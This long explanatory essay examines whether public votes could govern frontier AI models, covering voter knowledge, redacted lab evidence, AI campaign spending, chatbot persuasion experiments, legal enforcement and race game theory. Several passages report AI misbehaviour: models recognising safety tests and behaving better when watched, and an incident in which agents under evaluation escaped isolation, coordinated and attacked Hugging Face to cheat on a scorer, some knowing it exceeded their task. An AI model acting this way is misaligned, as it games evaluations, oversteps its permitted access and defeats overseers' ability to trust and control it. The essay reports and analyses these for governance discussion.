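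Romaniega argues that more diversity does not always help, because the variance of the guesses and their average squared error can't change separately. If the guesses were 2,000 and 16,000, the variance would rise to 49, but the average squared error would rise to 50, and the group would still be off by 1,000.

Landemore concedes that majority rule amplifies mistakes that most people share, but she doubts that this happens often in a free society where people are at least minimally informed and think in many different ways. Caplan thinks it happens all the time. For AI, the answer probably depends on the subject. A nurse, a translator and a programmer see different effects of AI at work, so together they may know a good deal about what it does to jobs. Almost no voters know independently whether a model can help with biological weapons, so their beliefs about this come from the same few reports.

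### What voters would need to know about a model

Before deciding on the release of a model such as Fable 5, a voter would need answers to at least the following questions.

| Question | Who has evidence about it |
|---|---|
| Does the model give attackers abilities they don't already have? | The company and the evaluators it lets in |
| How often do the safeguards fail? | The same people, and after the launch also those who try to get around them |
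| Can people get the same abilities from rival models? | Anyone able to test the rival models |
| What will happen to jobs? | Nobody in full, but workers and employers see parts of it |
| How will the company use the model internally if voters reject it? | The company |
| How much risk is acceptable? | Every voter can judge |

Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, argues that people often overestimate the technical knowledge that decisions about AI require, because many of these decisions concern privacy, work and other matters everyone can relate to, and experts can teach the basic technical ideas. The article also presents the opposing argument that scientists establish facts by testing, not by majority vote. The two positions are more compatible than they seem, because the first applies mostly to questions about jobs and acceptable risk, and the second mostly to questions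 about the model's abilities and safeguards.

Surveys give only a rough idea of what the public knows. Frazier noted that a third of Americans had heard a lot about AI. By June 2025 that share had risen to 47%, according to the Pew Research Center, a polling organization. But people can hear a lot about AI without understanding it. In December 2022, Pew tested whether American adults could recognize six everyday uses of AI, including spam filters and product recommendations, and 30% recognized all six. That was a few weeks after ChatGPT came out, and people have had much more contact with AI since. Even a perfect score would not show that someone can interpret a test of a model's safeguards. Official information could teach voters some of what they don't know, but most would have less time to study it than the members of a panel would.

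### Evidence that voters can't see

Some of the important evidence is secret. A voter deciding whether a company may use its models freely for AI research would want to know how much those models already speed up that research. METR investigated this at Anthropic with access to non-public data. Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's main result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own work probably caused most of the acceleration.

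Voters can read this conclusion but can't check it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said this information could help other developers move faster. This reasonable concern creates a dilemma for anyone who wants an informed vote on slowing AI down, because publishing the evidence could speed AI up.

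It also limits what public debate can do. In Bauer and Haret's model, a large group corrects its mistakes because each piece of evidence is held by at least one member who can share it. The few people who have seen Anthropic's data are not free to share it.

Secrecy can also make a company's public statements look more certain than its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. A voter who had read only the public version would not have known that the estimate was so close to two.

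Full access doesn't settle such questions either. METR found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were both very unsure how to combine it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Voters asked to decide whether a model had crossed such a threshold would face a question that people with the data could not answer confidently.

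Published test results can also mislead voters because frontier models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would in ordinary use. Suppose 20 out of 100 models would behave dangerously in ordinary use. If none of the 20 recognizes the test, they all fail, and every model that passes is harmless. If each of the 20 has a 90% chance of recognizing the test and behaving well, about 18 of them pass, along with the 80 harmless models. About 18% of the models that pass are then dangerous, compared with 20% of all the models, so a pass gives voters almost no information about whether a model is dangerous.

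The problem is smaller when a model displays an ability during a test, such as writing working attack code, because this shows that it has the ability. A company's announcement that its model passed every safety test is much harder to interpret, because voters would need to know how often the model recognized that it was being tested. Evaluators can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognize a test without writing that down.

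### Experts make mistakes too

Supporters of a public vote can reply that experts don't know the answers either. Experts disagree even when they have the same information. In May 2026, for example, METR (2026) judged that a risk report from Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, which METR thought was too small and too imprecisely worded to reveal much about the risk.

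Experts have also misjudged the pace of AI, often by expecting it to be slower. In 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The year by which the researchers gave this a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047. Many critics thought *AI 2027*, a forecast from 2025, was much too fast, but Mowshowitz calculates that the acceleration METR found is several months ahead of it.

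These mistakes are a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, but they don't make voters better informed. Most voters learn about AI from experts, directly or through the news, so they tend to repeat the experts' mistakes.

The comparison depends on how often each group's evidence misleads it. If 11 experts are each right 65% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right about 85% of the time. That is better than the large electorate in the false-message example, which is right 70% of the time. But experts can share mistakes too, since many of them studied at the same universities and work for the same companies. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a shared blind spot lowers each expert's accuracy to 35%. Their majority is then right about 64% of the time overall, slightly less often than the electorate.

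Experts' mistakes are a reason to hold a vote when voters have a source of knowledge other than the experts. For example, researchers who expect to be rich may not notice what a new model does to ordinary jobs, and the people who hold those jobs can tell them. But voters have no such source for judging whether a model behaves well only because it has recognized that it is being tested.

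## How campaigns of hype and doom could sway a vote

Voters who can't check for themselves whether a model is dangerous will hear about it from people who want their vote. Hype about what AI will do for people, or about how much their country would lose by falling behind China, could lead voters to approve a dangerous model, while exaggerated warnings of catastrophe could lead them to reject a useful one. In the United States, people on both sides now have enough money to run such a campaign.

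### Persuasion and deception

An alarming claim isn't always exaggerated. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how people discuss risks in public, quotes a 2023 editorial in Nature that dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks". The essay replies with the risk-management rule that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A 1% chance that a model helps to start an epidemic that kills ten million people means 100,000 expected deaths. Campaigners who have good evidence for the 1% can warn voters about it loudly without exaggerating, as long as they don't call the epidemic likely.

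A company can fairly say that its model could speed up the search for a cancer drug, but it exaggerates if it promises a cure. How plausible a claim about China is depends on the rule under discussion. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups that fight over AI policy, says that supporters of light regulation believe regulation helps China. They could be right about a rule that keeps American models off the market for a year, but it is much harder to see what China would gain from parental controls on American chatbots.

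A message can be true even if its sponsor stands to gain from it. Anthropic sells AI models and pays for campaigns to regulate them, and critics suspect that such regulation would burden smaller rivals more than Anthropic. OpenAI's president may profit if regulation stays light. These interests are reasons to check what they say, but they don't show whether a particular model is safe.

A better test is whether the message would still persuade voters if they knew what the speaker knows. A message that passes is persuasion, even if it is one-sided or emotional, while one that works only because the speaker is hiding or misstating something is deception. A company that advertises that its model passed every safety test deceives voters if it knows that the model recognized most of them as tests, even though the advertisement is literally true. An activist who says that experts expect AI to wipe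 out humanity also deceives voters if she knows what surveys of experts have found. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome that bad at 5%.

Anthropic's public statement that AI had "not yet" doubled the pace of its research is a borderline case, because readers who knew the company's private estimate might have worried more. The test also catches only dishonesty. Someone who sincerely puts the chance of extinction at 90% passes it, but may still mislead millions of people if the true figure is far lower. Election authorities could seldom enforce such a test, because they can't see what a speaker believes. They can more easily make campaigns disclose their funders.

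### Who pays for each side

The largest group on the industry's side is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). It wants light regulation and national AI rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). Brockman later dropped plans to give another $25 million, partly because OpenAI employees rebelled, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026).

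Two former members of Congress founded the main opposing group, Public First Action, in late 2025. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026 and promised another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). Anthropic said the group could not use the July money to influence any candidate's election. But federal law lets such groups run issue advertisements, the kind a ballot campaign needs.

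Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, object more to who controls AI than to the technology itself. Guardrails Alliance, which had raised $11.7 million by October, gets money from AI workers and teachers' unions. So the people who warn about AI are not short of money. By Gage's count, super PACs that wanted stronger rules had spent $44.4 million by November 6, and those on the industry's side had spent $27.9 million. Sataua cites a different tracker with a total of $79 million across 68 seats in Congress.

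Donors gave far more than that. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts gifts from AI developers, executives and investors at over $180 million before the midterms, including money for groups that don't name their donors. The center campaigns for limits on political spending, and its total includes Anthropic's gifts. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million unspent. The money is also hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

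| Group | Main funders | Result in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Three Republicans it backed in close races lost; a Democrat it backed won in Florida |
| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

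The industry's side did worse, but AI money may have had little effect on that result. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and nine of the ten candidates in the last row were Republicans. Public First's candidates mostly won if they were Democrats and lost if they were Republicans, which also suggests that the money made little difference. Many candidates also raised the subject themselves. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 races ran advertisements against tech companies or data centers.

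Win rates can also mislead when a group mostly backs favorites. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examines Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that boasted of winning about 92% of its races. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York, so party can't explain it. Public First spent about $15 million to support Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, Lasher rejected both camps but promised to regulate AI companies, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Leading the Future's money may have helped defeat Bores, but it didn't get the group a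 friendlier member of Congress.

This is weak evidence that AI money can decide elections. A ballot question about an AI model might be easier to influence, since it would have no party label to guide voters, as candidates in a general election do. The model's developer would also have more to lose. If losing the vote would cut Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation by 1%, or $15 billion, the company could spend $1.5 billion to raise its chance of winning by ten percentage points and break even on average. That is about 19 times what all the AI super PACs spent on congressional races.

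### How firmly people hold their views

In September 2026, a new organization launched by Bores commissioned a poll of 1,502 registered voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that voters in both parties thought the American public should decide the future of AI, not billionaires in Silicon Valley. Few people would choose the billionaires, so this doesn't show how much voters want to make the decisions themselves. The same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about, which means it had low salience (how much an issue matters to voters compared with others).

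People who care little about an issue have usually thought little about it, so a new argument can change their minds more easily. But they are also less likely to notice it. A campaign would therefore have to pay to get their attention, which favors the side with more money.

AI seemed to matter more by November. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Both results can be true, because a voter can call AI a major factor and still rank it below other issues. The exit poll also asked about data centers, which affect electricity bills and neighborhoods. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that more voters named other factors, such as corruption and the cost of living.

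There is also evidence that public opinion is stable. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* concludes from earlier surveys that Americans' concern about AI consistently outweighs their excitement. In the five national polls from 2026, a majority gave the cautious answer whatever the wording. But the same paper notes that many people say they are equally concerned and excited when a survey offers that option. Campaigners would compete for this ambivalent group. Most voters would also first hear of the model on the ballot during the campaign.

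### What alarming headlines do

Critics of talk about extinction often also complain that it distracts people from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone.

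People who read about existential threats rated AI as more capable of causing them. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 6% to 7% of the scale's range. Their concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment they rated the impact of such harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses. In the larger third experiment the rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

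So alarming headlines alarm people only a little, and they don't seem to push other worries aside. The participants read for a few minutes and gave their ratings straight away, so the experiments can't show what months of advertising would do, or whether anyone would vote differently. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the results don't show how such talk affects institutions' agendas and funding. In a public vote, such effects would matter most when the question is drafted. Drafters who had heard mainly about extinction might write a question that ignored jobs, even if voters cared more about jobs.

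### Chatbots as campaigners

A chatbot can argue with each voter separately and answer their objections. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which more than 5,800 people in the United States, Canada and Poland talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates in a national election. Americans moved toward the chatbot's candidate by a couple of points on a 100-point scale, and Canadians and Poles moved further. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American effect was small but much larger than that of a typical video advertisement. About a third of the effect remained after a month, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the experiments.

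The largest shift came when about 500 people in Massachusetts talked with a chatbot about a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that support rose by nearly 15 points among skeptics when the chatbot argued for the measure, and fell considerably among supporters when it argued against. People could rely less on party loyalty here than in the presidential race. The same would probably be true of a vote on an AI model, though Democrats and Republicans have begun to disagree about AI.

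A shift of 15 points on a 100-point scale changes someone's side only if it takes them past the middle, so it does not mean that 15% of voters switched. Someone who moves from 40 to 55 has switched, but someone who moves from 20 to 35 is still opposed. The effect on a result depends on how many people are near the middle and how many talk to the chatbot. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, so the effect might be different in a real campaign.

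To find out what makes chatbots persuasive, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The main results were:

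- **Conversation beats reading.** GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, moved opinions about 3 points further in a conversation than in a 200-word written message, and at least 36% of the conversation's effect was still there a month later.
- **Facts work best.** Models that the researchers told to give facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points. Those they told only to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3. Each additional checkable claim went with about 0.3 points more.
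- **Personal data help little.** Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point.
- **Small models can catch up.** The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade best. With its help, a small model that anyone can download went from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o.

The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Across all the conversations, 81% of the claims were accurate. When the researchers told a newer version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a campaign combining all the most persuasive methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at first, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

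The false claims don't seem to make the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that produces many claims quickly gets more of them wrong. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A campaign that sends out such a chatbot might not be lying about any single claim, if lying depends on what the speaker knows. But if the campaign knows that three in ten claims are wrong and doesn't tell voters, it is deceiving them.

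These models date from May 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are more capable. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI now persuades better than expert human persuaders, again mostly because it makes more claims. The advantage disappeared when researchers limited how much information the AI could deliver. Getting people to listen may be the bigger obstacle for campaigners. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have a long, demanding political discussion with an AI outside a paid survey.

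In a vote on AI, however, many voters would start the conversation themselves. They might ask ChatGPT whether to approve the next version of ChatGPT. Its maker could train it to lean slightly toward yes, and a single user would have no way to notice. Researchers could detect this bias by asking chatbots from several companies the same questions before the vote. Election law could require companies to give researchers access for these tests.

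### Automated initiatives

AI could influence a vote long before voting begins. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), David Altman, a political scientist in Chile, argues that AI makes citizens' initiatives cheaper and more frequent because it can draft the law, find likely signers and tailor arguments to each voter. Altman has long regarded initiatives as "safety valves" that let citizens act when politicians ignore them, but he fears that AI could turn them into a source of instability.

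Altman illustrates this with an imaginary European country in 2029. A secretly financed AI model finds that people are anxious about the economy and immigration, drafts an initiative for mass deportations, and runs a signature drive that takes days instead of years. During the campaign, thousands of invented mothers and retired soldiers argue for it online, making its support appear overwhelming. It passes with 58% of the vote. His remedies include watermarks on AI-generated material, AI platforms that serve the public interest, and independent audits of algorithms.

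The experiments support some parts of this scenario better than others. Tailored arguments are an important part of it, but tailoring added very little persuasive effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. None of the experiments tested invented crowds, which could sway voters because people often take their cue from what others seem to think. If voters believed the crowds were real, many would make the same mistake at once, which is when a large electorate is least reliable. In places such as California, where people must sign petitions on paper, AI can identify whom a campaign should approach, but people still have to collect the signatures in person.

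### California's vote on labeling food

Companies have already spent heavily to change voters' minds about a technology. In November 2012, Californians voted on Proposition 37, which would have required labels on many genetically modified foods. In a September poll by the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times, 61% supported it and 25% opposed it. Opponents, funded mostly by seed and food companies, then spent about $46 million, roughly five times as much as supporters. By late October, support had dropped to 44%, with 42% opposed. On election day, 51.4% voted no.

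The companies' spending may have decided the result. Voters who were undecided in September made up 14% of the sample, so even if all of them had voted no, the opposition would have reached only 39%. If the poll was accurate and the people who voted were similar to those polled, at least another 12% of voters must have switched from yes to no.

But advertising was only one possible reason. Support for initiatives often falls as election day approaches, because voters who develop doubts tend to vote no. Most of the state's large newspapers advised readers to reject the measure. It exempted restaurant meals and alcohol, which struck some people as arbitrary, and it allowed private lawsuits against grocers. Comparing well-funded campaigns with poorly funded ones can also mislead researchers. Companies spend most when they expect to lose, so cheap campaigns against unpopular measures can seem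 more effective than expensive ones against popular measures. Isolating the effect of the advertising would have required a comparable electorate that didn't see it.

The campaign also shows how persuasion and deception can go together. The opponents argued that labels would raise food prices, a disputed forecast that voters could weigh. They also ran a television advertisement that said a critic of the measure was from Stanford University. He was a fellow at the Hoover Institution, a research center on the Stanford campus, and the campaign changed the advertisement after the university complained. Viewers who thought that Stanford was taking a side would have been less impressed if they had known that it wasn't.

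A smaller effort than the companies' could have reversed a result this close. If supporters had used chatbots that reached one voter in ten and switched one in six of those from no to yes, the measure would have passed with about 50.3%, provided the other side did nothing similar. In a vote on AI, both sides would probably use chatbots. Most of the money in 2012 was on one side, but AI developers and investors now fund both, so their campaigns might partly cancel out.

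### Where else the money would go

Industries that fund campaigns also spend money to influence legislators, though people who distrust campaigns often conclude that legislators should decide instead. Campaign Legal Center describes how industries pay to get candidates elected and then lobby them in office. Influencing a few hundred members of Congress may also cost less than influencing millions of voters.

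A super PAC can influence legislators without winning many elections. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency industry's power in Congress came from members' fear of its money. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor who now gives to candidates open to regulating AI, told Curi that he got involved so that politicians would not be too afraid to speak. Voters are harder to intimidate, because they cast a secret ballot and have no seat to lose. But unlike voters, legislators have staff who can check a lobbyist's claims and a chance to correct a mistake the following year.

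Campaigns can also teach voters something. Facts worked best in the chatbot experiments, and when Lin and colleagues kept their chatbots from using them, the effect fell by more than half. Bores said after losing that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Voters may end up better informed if each side answers the other's claims, but if only one side can afford to reach them, they may learn many facts that all support that side.

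A legal cap on spending would prevent this, but American states can't impose one. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that barred companies from spending on ballot questions that didn't affect their business. States can still require disclosure and give voters a source of information that no campaign controls. California, for example, sends voters an official guide with a neutral analysis of each measure and arguments from both sides.

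Mailed ballot guides can change how people vote. Todd Rogers and Joel Middleton showed this in a 2015 article about Oregon, where people vote by mail and can read a guide with the ballot in front of them. An advocacy group mailed its own guide to households in some randomly chosen precincts and not in others. In the official results, the guide moved votes toward the group's recommendations. Because the precincts were chosen at random, the experiment establishes cause, which the California vote can't do. An official guide would also have to compete with guides mailed by such groups.

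For a vote on an AI model, an official guide could print independent evaluators' results next to the company's own and state how far experts disagree about the risks. A chatbot could explain the guide to voters. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* notes that such tools can adapt to what a person already knows and work in dozens of languages, but can also state falsehoods confidently or favor one side. A newspaper can correct an error in a printed guide before the vote because everyone gets the same text, but a chatbot may make a different error with each voter that nobody else would see.

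## What happens after voters say no

Even if no campaign misleads voters, their vote can't stop a model by itself. Someone needs the legal power to order the company to stop, and the order has to cover everything the company does with the model. Companies in other countries may also continue with their own models.

### Where a national vote would bind

Swiss citizens have the most powerful procedure. If they collect 100,000 signatures for an amendment to the federal constitution, the country votes on it, and it becomes law if a majority of voters and a majority of cantons approve it. Irish voters must approve every constitutional amendment, but only parliament can propose one. Italians can force a vote to repeal all or part of an existing law, so they could repeal a law that permits a model but couldn't ban a model that no law mentions. The European Union's AI Act also limits Ireland's and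 Italy's power to add their own restrictions on AI systems.

Politicians still have to carry out a binding result. In 2014, 50.3% of Swiss voters approved an amendment that required annual immigration quotas within three years. Quotas would have broken an agreement with the EU, so parliament passed a law that gave local job seekers some advantages instead of setting quotas. A Swiss vote against a frontier model could end the same way if trading partners objected. Even if parliament carried out the result faithfully, the vote would mostly affect the model's use in Switzerland, because the leading developers are American and Chinese.

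The United States has no procedure for a binding national vote. Congress makes federal law, and Congress or a convention proposes constitutional amendments, which the states then ratify. Neither process includes a national popular vote. The advisory vote that Frazier proposes could guide Congress, but a "no" would not stop anything until Congress passed a statute.

People disagree about whether the president already has the power to control when companies develop AI above a certain level of capability. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, calls this "pacing". The group thinks the government could already require it of American companies. A reader replied that no law allows it, and that officials would need either a rule under an existing statute or a new act of Congress. The suspension of Fable 5 in June showed that export controls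 can take a finished model off the market, but it didn't show that officials can stop a company from training one.

### What a state or city could stop

About half the states let citizens put laws on the ballot, and such a law can affect companies elsewhere. In 2018 Californians banned the sale of pork from pigs raised in very small pens, wherever the farm was. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in 2023, although nearly all of California's pork came from other states. By the same reasoning, a state might be able to bar a company from offering a model to its residents. But the company could argue that barring the model restricts speech, since a chatbot produces language. Congress could also override the state with a national law.

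The state's attorney general would normally enforce such a ban by asking a court for an order and fines. The size of the fines would depend on what counts as a violation. At $1,000 per violation, a company that illegally served a million residents would owe $1 billion if each resident counted as a violation, but $1,000 if the whole launch counted as one. The company could block most residents by checking where their internet connections come from, though some would get around this by routing their traffic through another state.

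Cities control much less. They can block a company's data center or stop their own departments from buying a model, but the company can train the model in another town, and residents can still use it online.

### A rejected model inside the company

Even if a government enforces a vote against release, the company can keep running the model in its own data centers. It can use the model for its own research and programming, and sell products made with the model's help. Losing the revenue from a release might still discourage the company from training a similar model.

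A model that voters reject could also do harm without being released. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps without asking a person about each one. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in May, while OpenAI was training several research models it did not intend to release. Agents that should have been isolated found ways to reach each other and the internet. One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't grasp its significance, and the company resumed testing.

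The test was a set of 898 hacking exercises, some of which may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed with each other during the incident. Agents looked for ways to cheat on them instead of giving up.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by METR, estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. Some recognized that the attack went beyond their assignment and took part anyway. The agents were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't contain, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

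A vote on release would not have prevented this. The model that did most of the damage "was not intended for public use" (OpenAI's technical report, quoted by CyberScoop), and only a few employees used it. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, but OpenAI was testing them with fewer safeguards than the customer version had. Voters could have rejected the customer version without affecting the test.

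Regulators may also miss incidents involving internal models. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover the internal model. Kwon and Casper similarly found that the law only partly covers internal use.

The two accounts differ in how much outsiders could check. Wijk and colleagues read unredacted records of the agents' reasoning, but they spent only six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at the week of the attack. They did not investigate the events during training, so almost everything known about May and June comes from OpenAI. The company has reason to play down its mistakes, though its account includes embarrassing ones, such as its failure to notice warning signs.

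### Would a vote before training help?

If voters could refuse permission before training starts, a no vote would leave the company with no model to use internally. But voters would have to decide before anyone could test the model, based only on the planned computing power and the company's earlier models. OpenAI was training several research models at once that spring, and holding a separate vote on each would have been impractical even if the public had known they existed.

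Voters could more sensibly decide on the conditions for training. For example, a law could require a company to stop a training run and call in outside inspectors if agents get unauthorized access to the internet. OpenAI's agents first got such access on May 26, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody would have needed to predict the model's abilities, because the rule would have depended on what the agents did.

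Somebody would still have to notice and report the problem. OpenAI employees saw warning signs but didn't stop the tests, and according to The Next Web, the tests also continued after an alert in June. A legal duty to report might have made employees take the signs more seriously, but inspectors with their own access would be a better safeguard.

After the attack, OpenAI locked away the internal model, delayed its most advanced training runs and tightened its security. Companies can therefore slow down without a vote when they see a danger clearly enough. Voters would have to decide whether companies should wait for that kind of evidence.

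### Borders and copies

A ban on training applies where the computers are, so a company can escape it by using computers somewhere else. If Californians banned large training runs, a company in San Francisco could rent a data center in Texas without moving any employees. A national ban would be harder to avoid, because Congress can regulate American companies that train abroad and restrict exports of the advanced chips they would need there. A company could move its headquarters and researchers to another country, but it would still have to get chips.

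A ban on sales applies where the customers are, so a company can't avoid it by moving, but the ban protects only those customers. Setting conditions for sale can have more influence outside the state than rejecting a model outright. Suppose 10% of a company's revenue comes from a state whose voters demand outside tests that cost 1% of revenue. The company will probably run the tests, and users everywhere will benefit. If the voters instead reject the model whatever the company does, it will lose the 10% and sell the same model to everyone else.

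If voters rejected an American model, some of its would-be customers would probably switch to a Chinese one that no American electorate had approved. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models, which they can download and run themselves.

Congress could bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Such a rule can work for large companies, which officials can inspect. A government could also order platforms such as Hugging Face to take down a model, but it couldn't delete the copies people had already downloaded.

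Some of the industry regards open weights as a form of protection. In a talk transcribed by SayIt (2026), a public archive of speeches, Audrey Tang describes a statement from AI companies, supported by the heads of Nvidia and Microsoft, that calls openness potentially one of the most important paths to AI safety. Researchers can study a model more thoroughly if they can download it. But voters who allow an open-weight release can't reverse it if they later regret it. They therefore have more reason to vote before an open-weight release than before the release of a model that a company can switch off.

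OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to soon match the abilities of its July agents. If that takes six months, a vote to keep a hacking model off the market delays the danger by six months. The delay could be valuable if programmers use it to repair vulnerable software, but of little use otherwise.

### Two games

Many people conclude that a vote to slow down would be futile or even dangerous. *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the online forum LessWrong that disputes this view, summarizes it as the claim that "they" will build powerful AI if "we" don't, which would be worse. "They" may be a rival company but is most often China.

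Landemore and Tang reply that AI companies are racing each other within a larger race between the United States and China. They think both races can end without a world government, because neither is a simple prisoner's dilemma. American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding regulation at home, so ending that race would also remove the best excuse for the one between companies.

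In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whether or not the other races. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for the two countries, with A's number first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if B slows down, and 2 instead of nothing if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 4 if both had slowed down.

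The stag hunt comes from a parable by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag, which would feed them for days, but only if they all stay at their posts. If any hunter leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the stag escapes. In Landemore and Tang's version, the stag is a pace slow enough to make frontier AI safe, and the hare is the temporary lead that one company or country can gain by racing.

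| Stag hunt | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing while the other side slows down is now worth 3 instead of 5, because a lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader, is worth less than a shared slowdown. If B slows down, A should too. In a Fortune essay (2026), Boris Babic and Brian Wong explain that this game has two stable outcomes: everyone cooperates, or everyone acts alone. They also compare US-China competition to a stag hunt, though in their version the reward for cooperating includes gains from trade and the prevention of dangerous mistakes.

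Cooperation isn't guaranteed, even though both sides prefer it. If *q* is the probability that B slows down, A's expected payoff is 4*q* if it slows down and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) if it races. Slowing down is better only if *q* is above two-thirds, so a country that thinks its rival is 60% likely to keep its word will race.

Landemore and Tang want to give each side the confidence it lacks through verification and a global citizens' assembly, which would act as a witness both sides believe. If together they raised each side's confidence from 60% to 80%, both would slow down without anyone forcing them.

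In a prisoner's dilemma, assurance alone would fail, because A would get 5 by racing even if it were certain that B had slowed down. The agreement would also need a penalty for racing. A penalty of 2 points would reduce that payoff to 3 and turn the game into a stag hunt. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, favors an agreement of this kind, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, and thinks it could work without trust.

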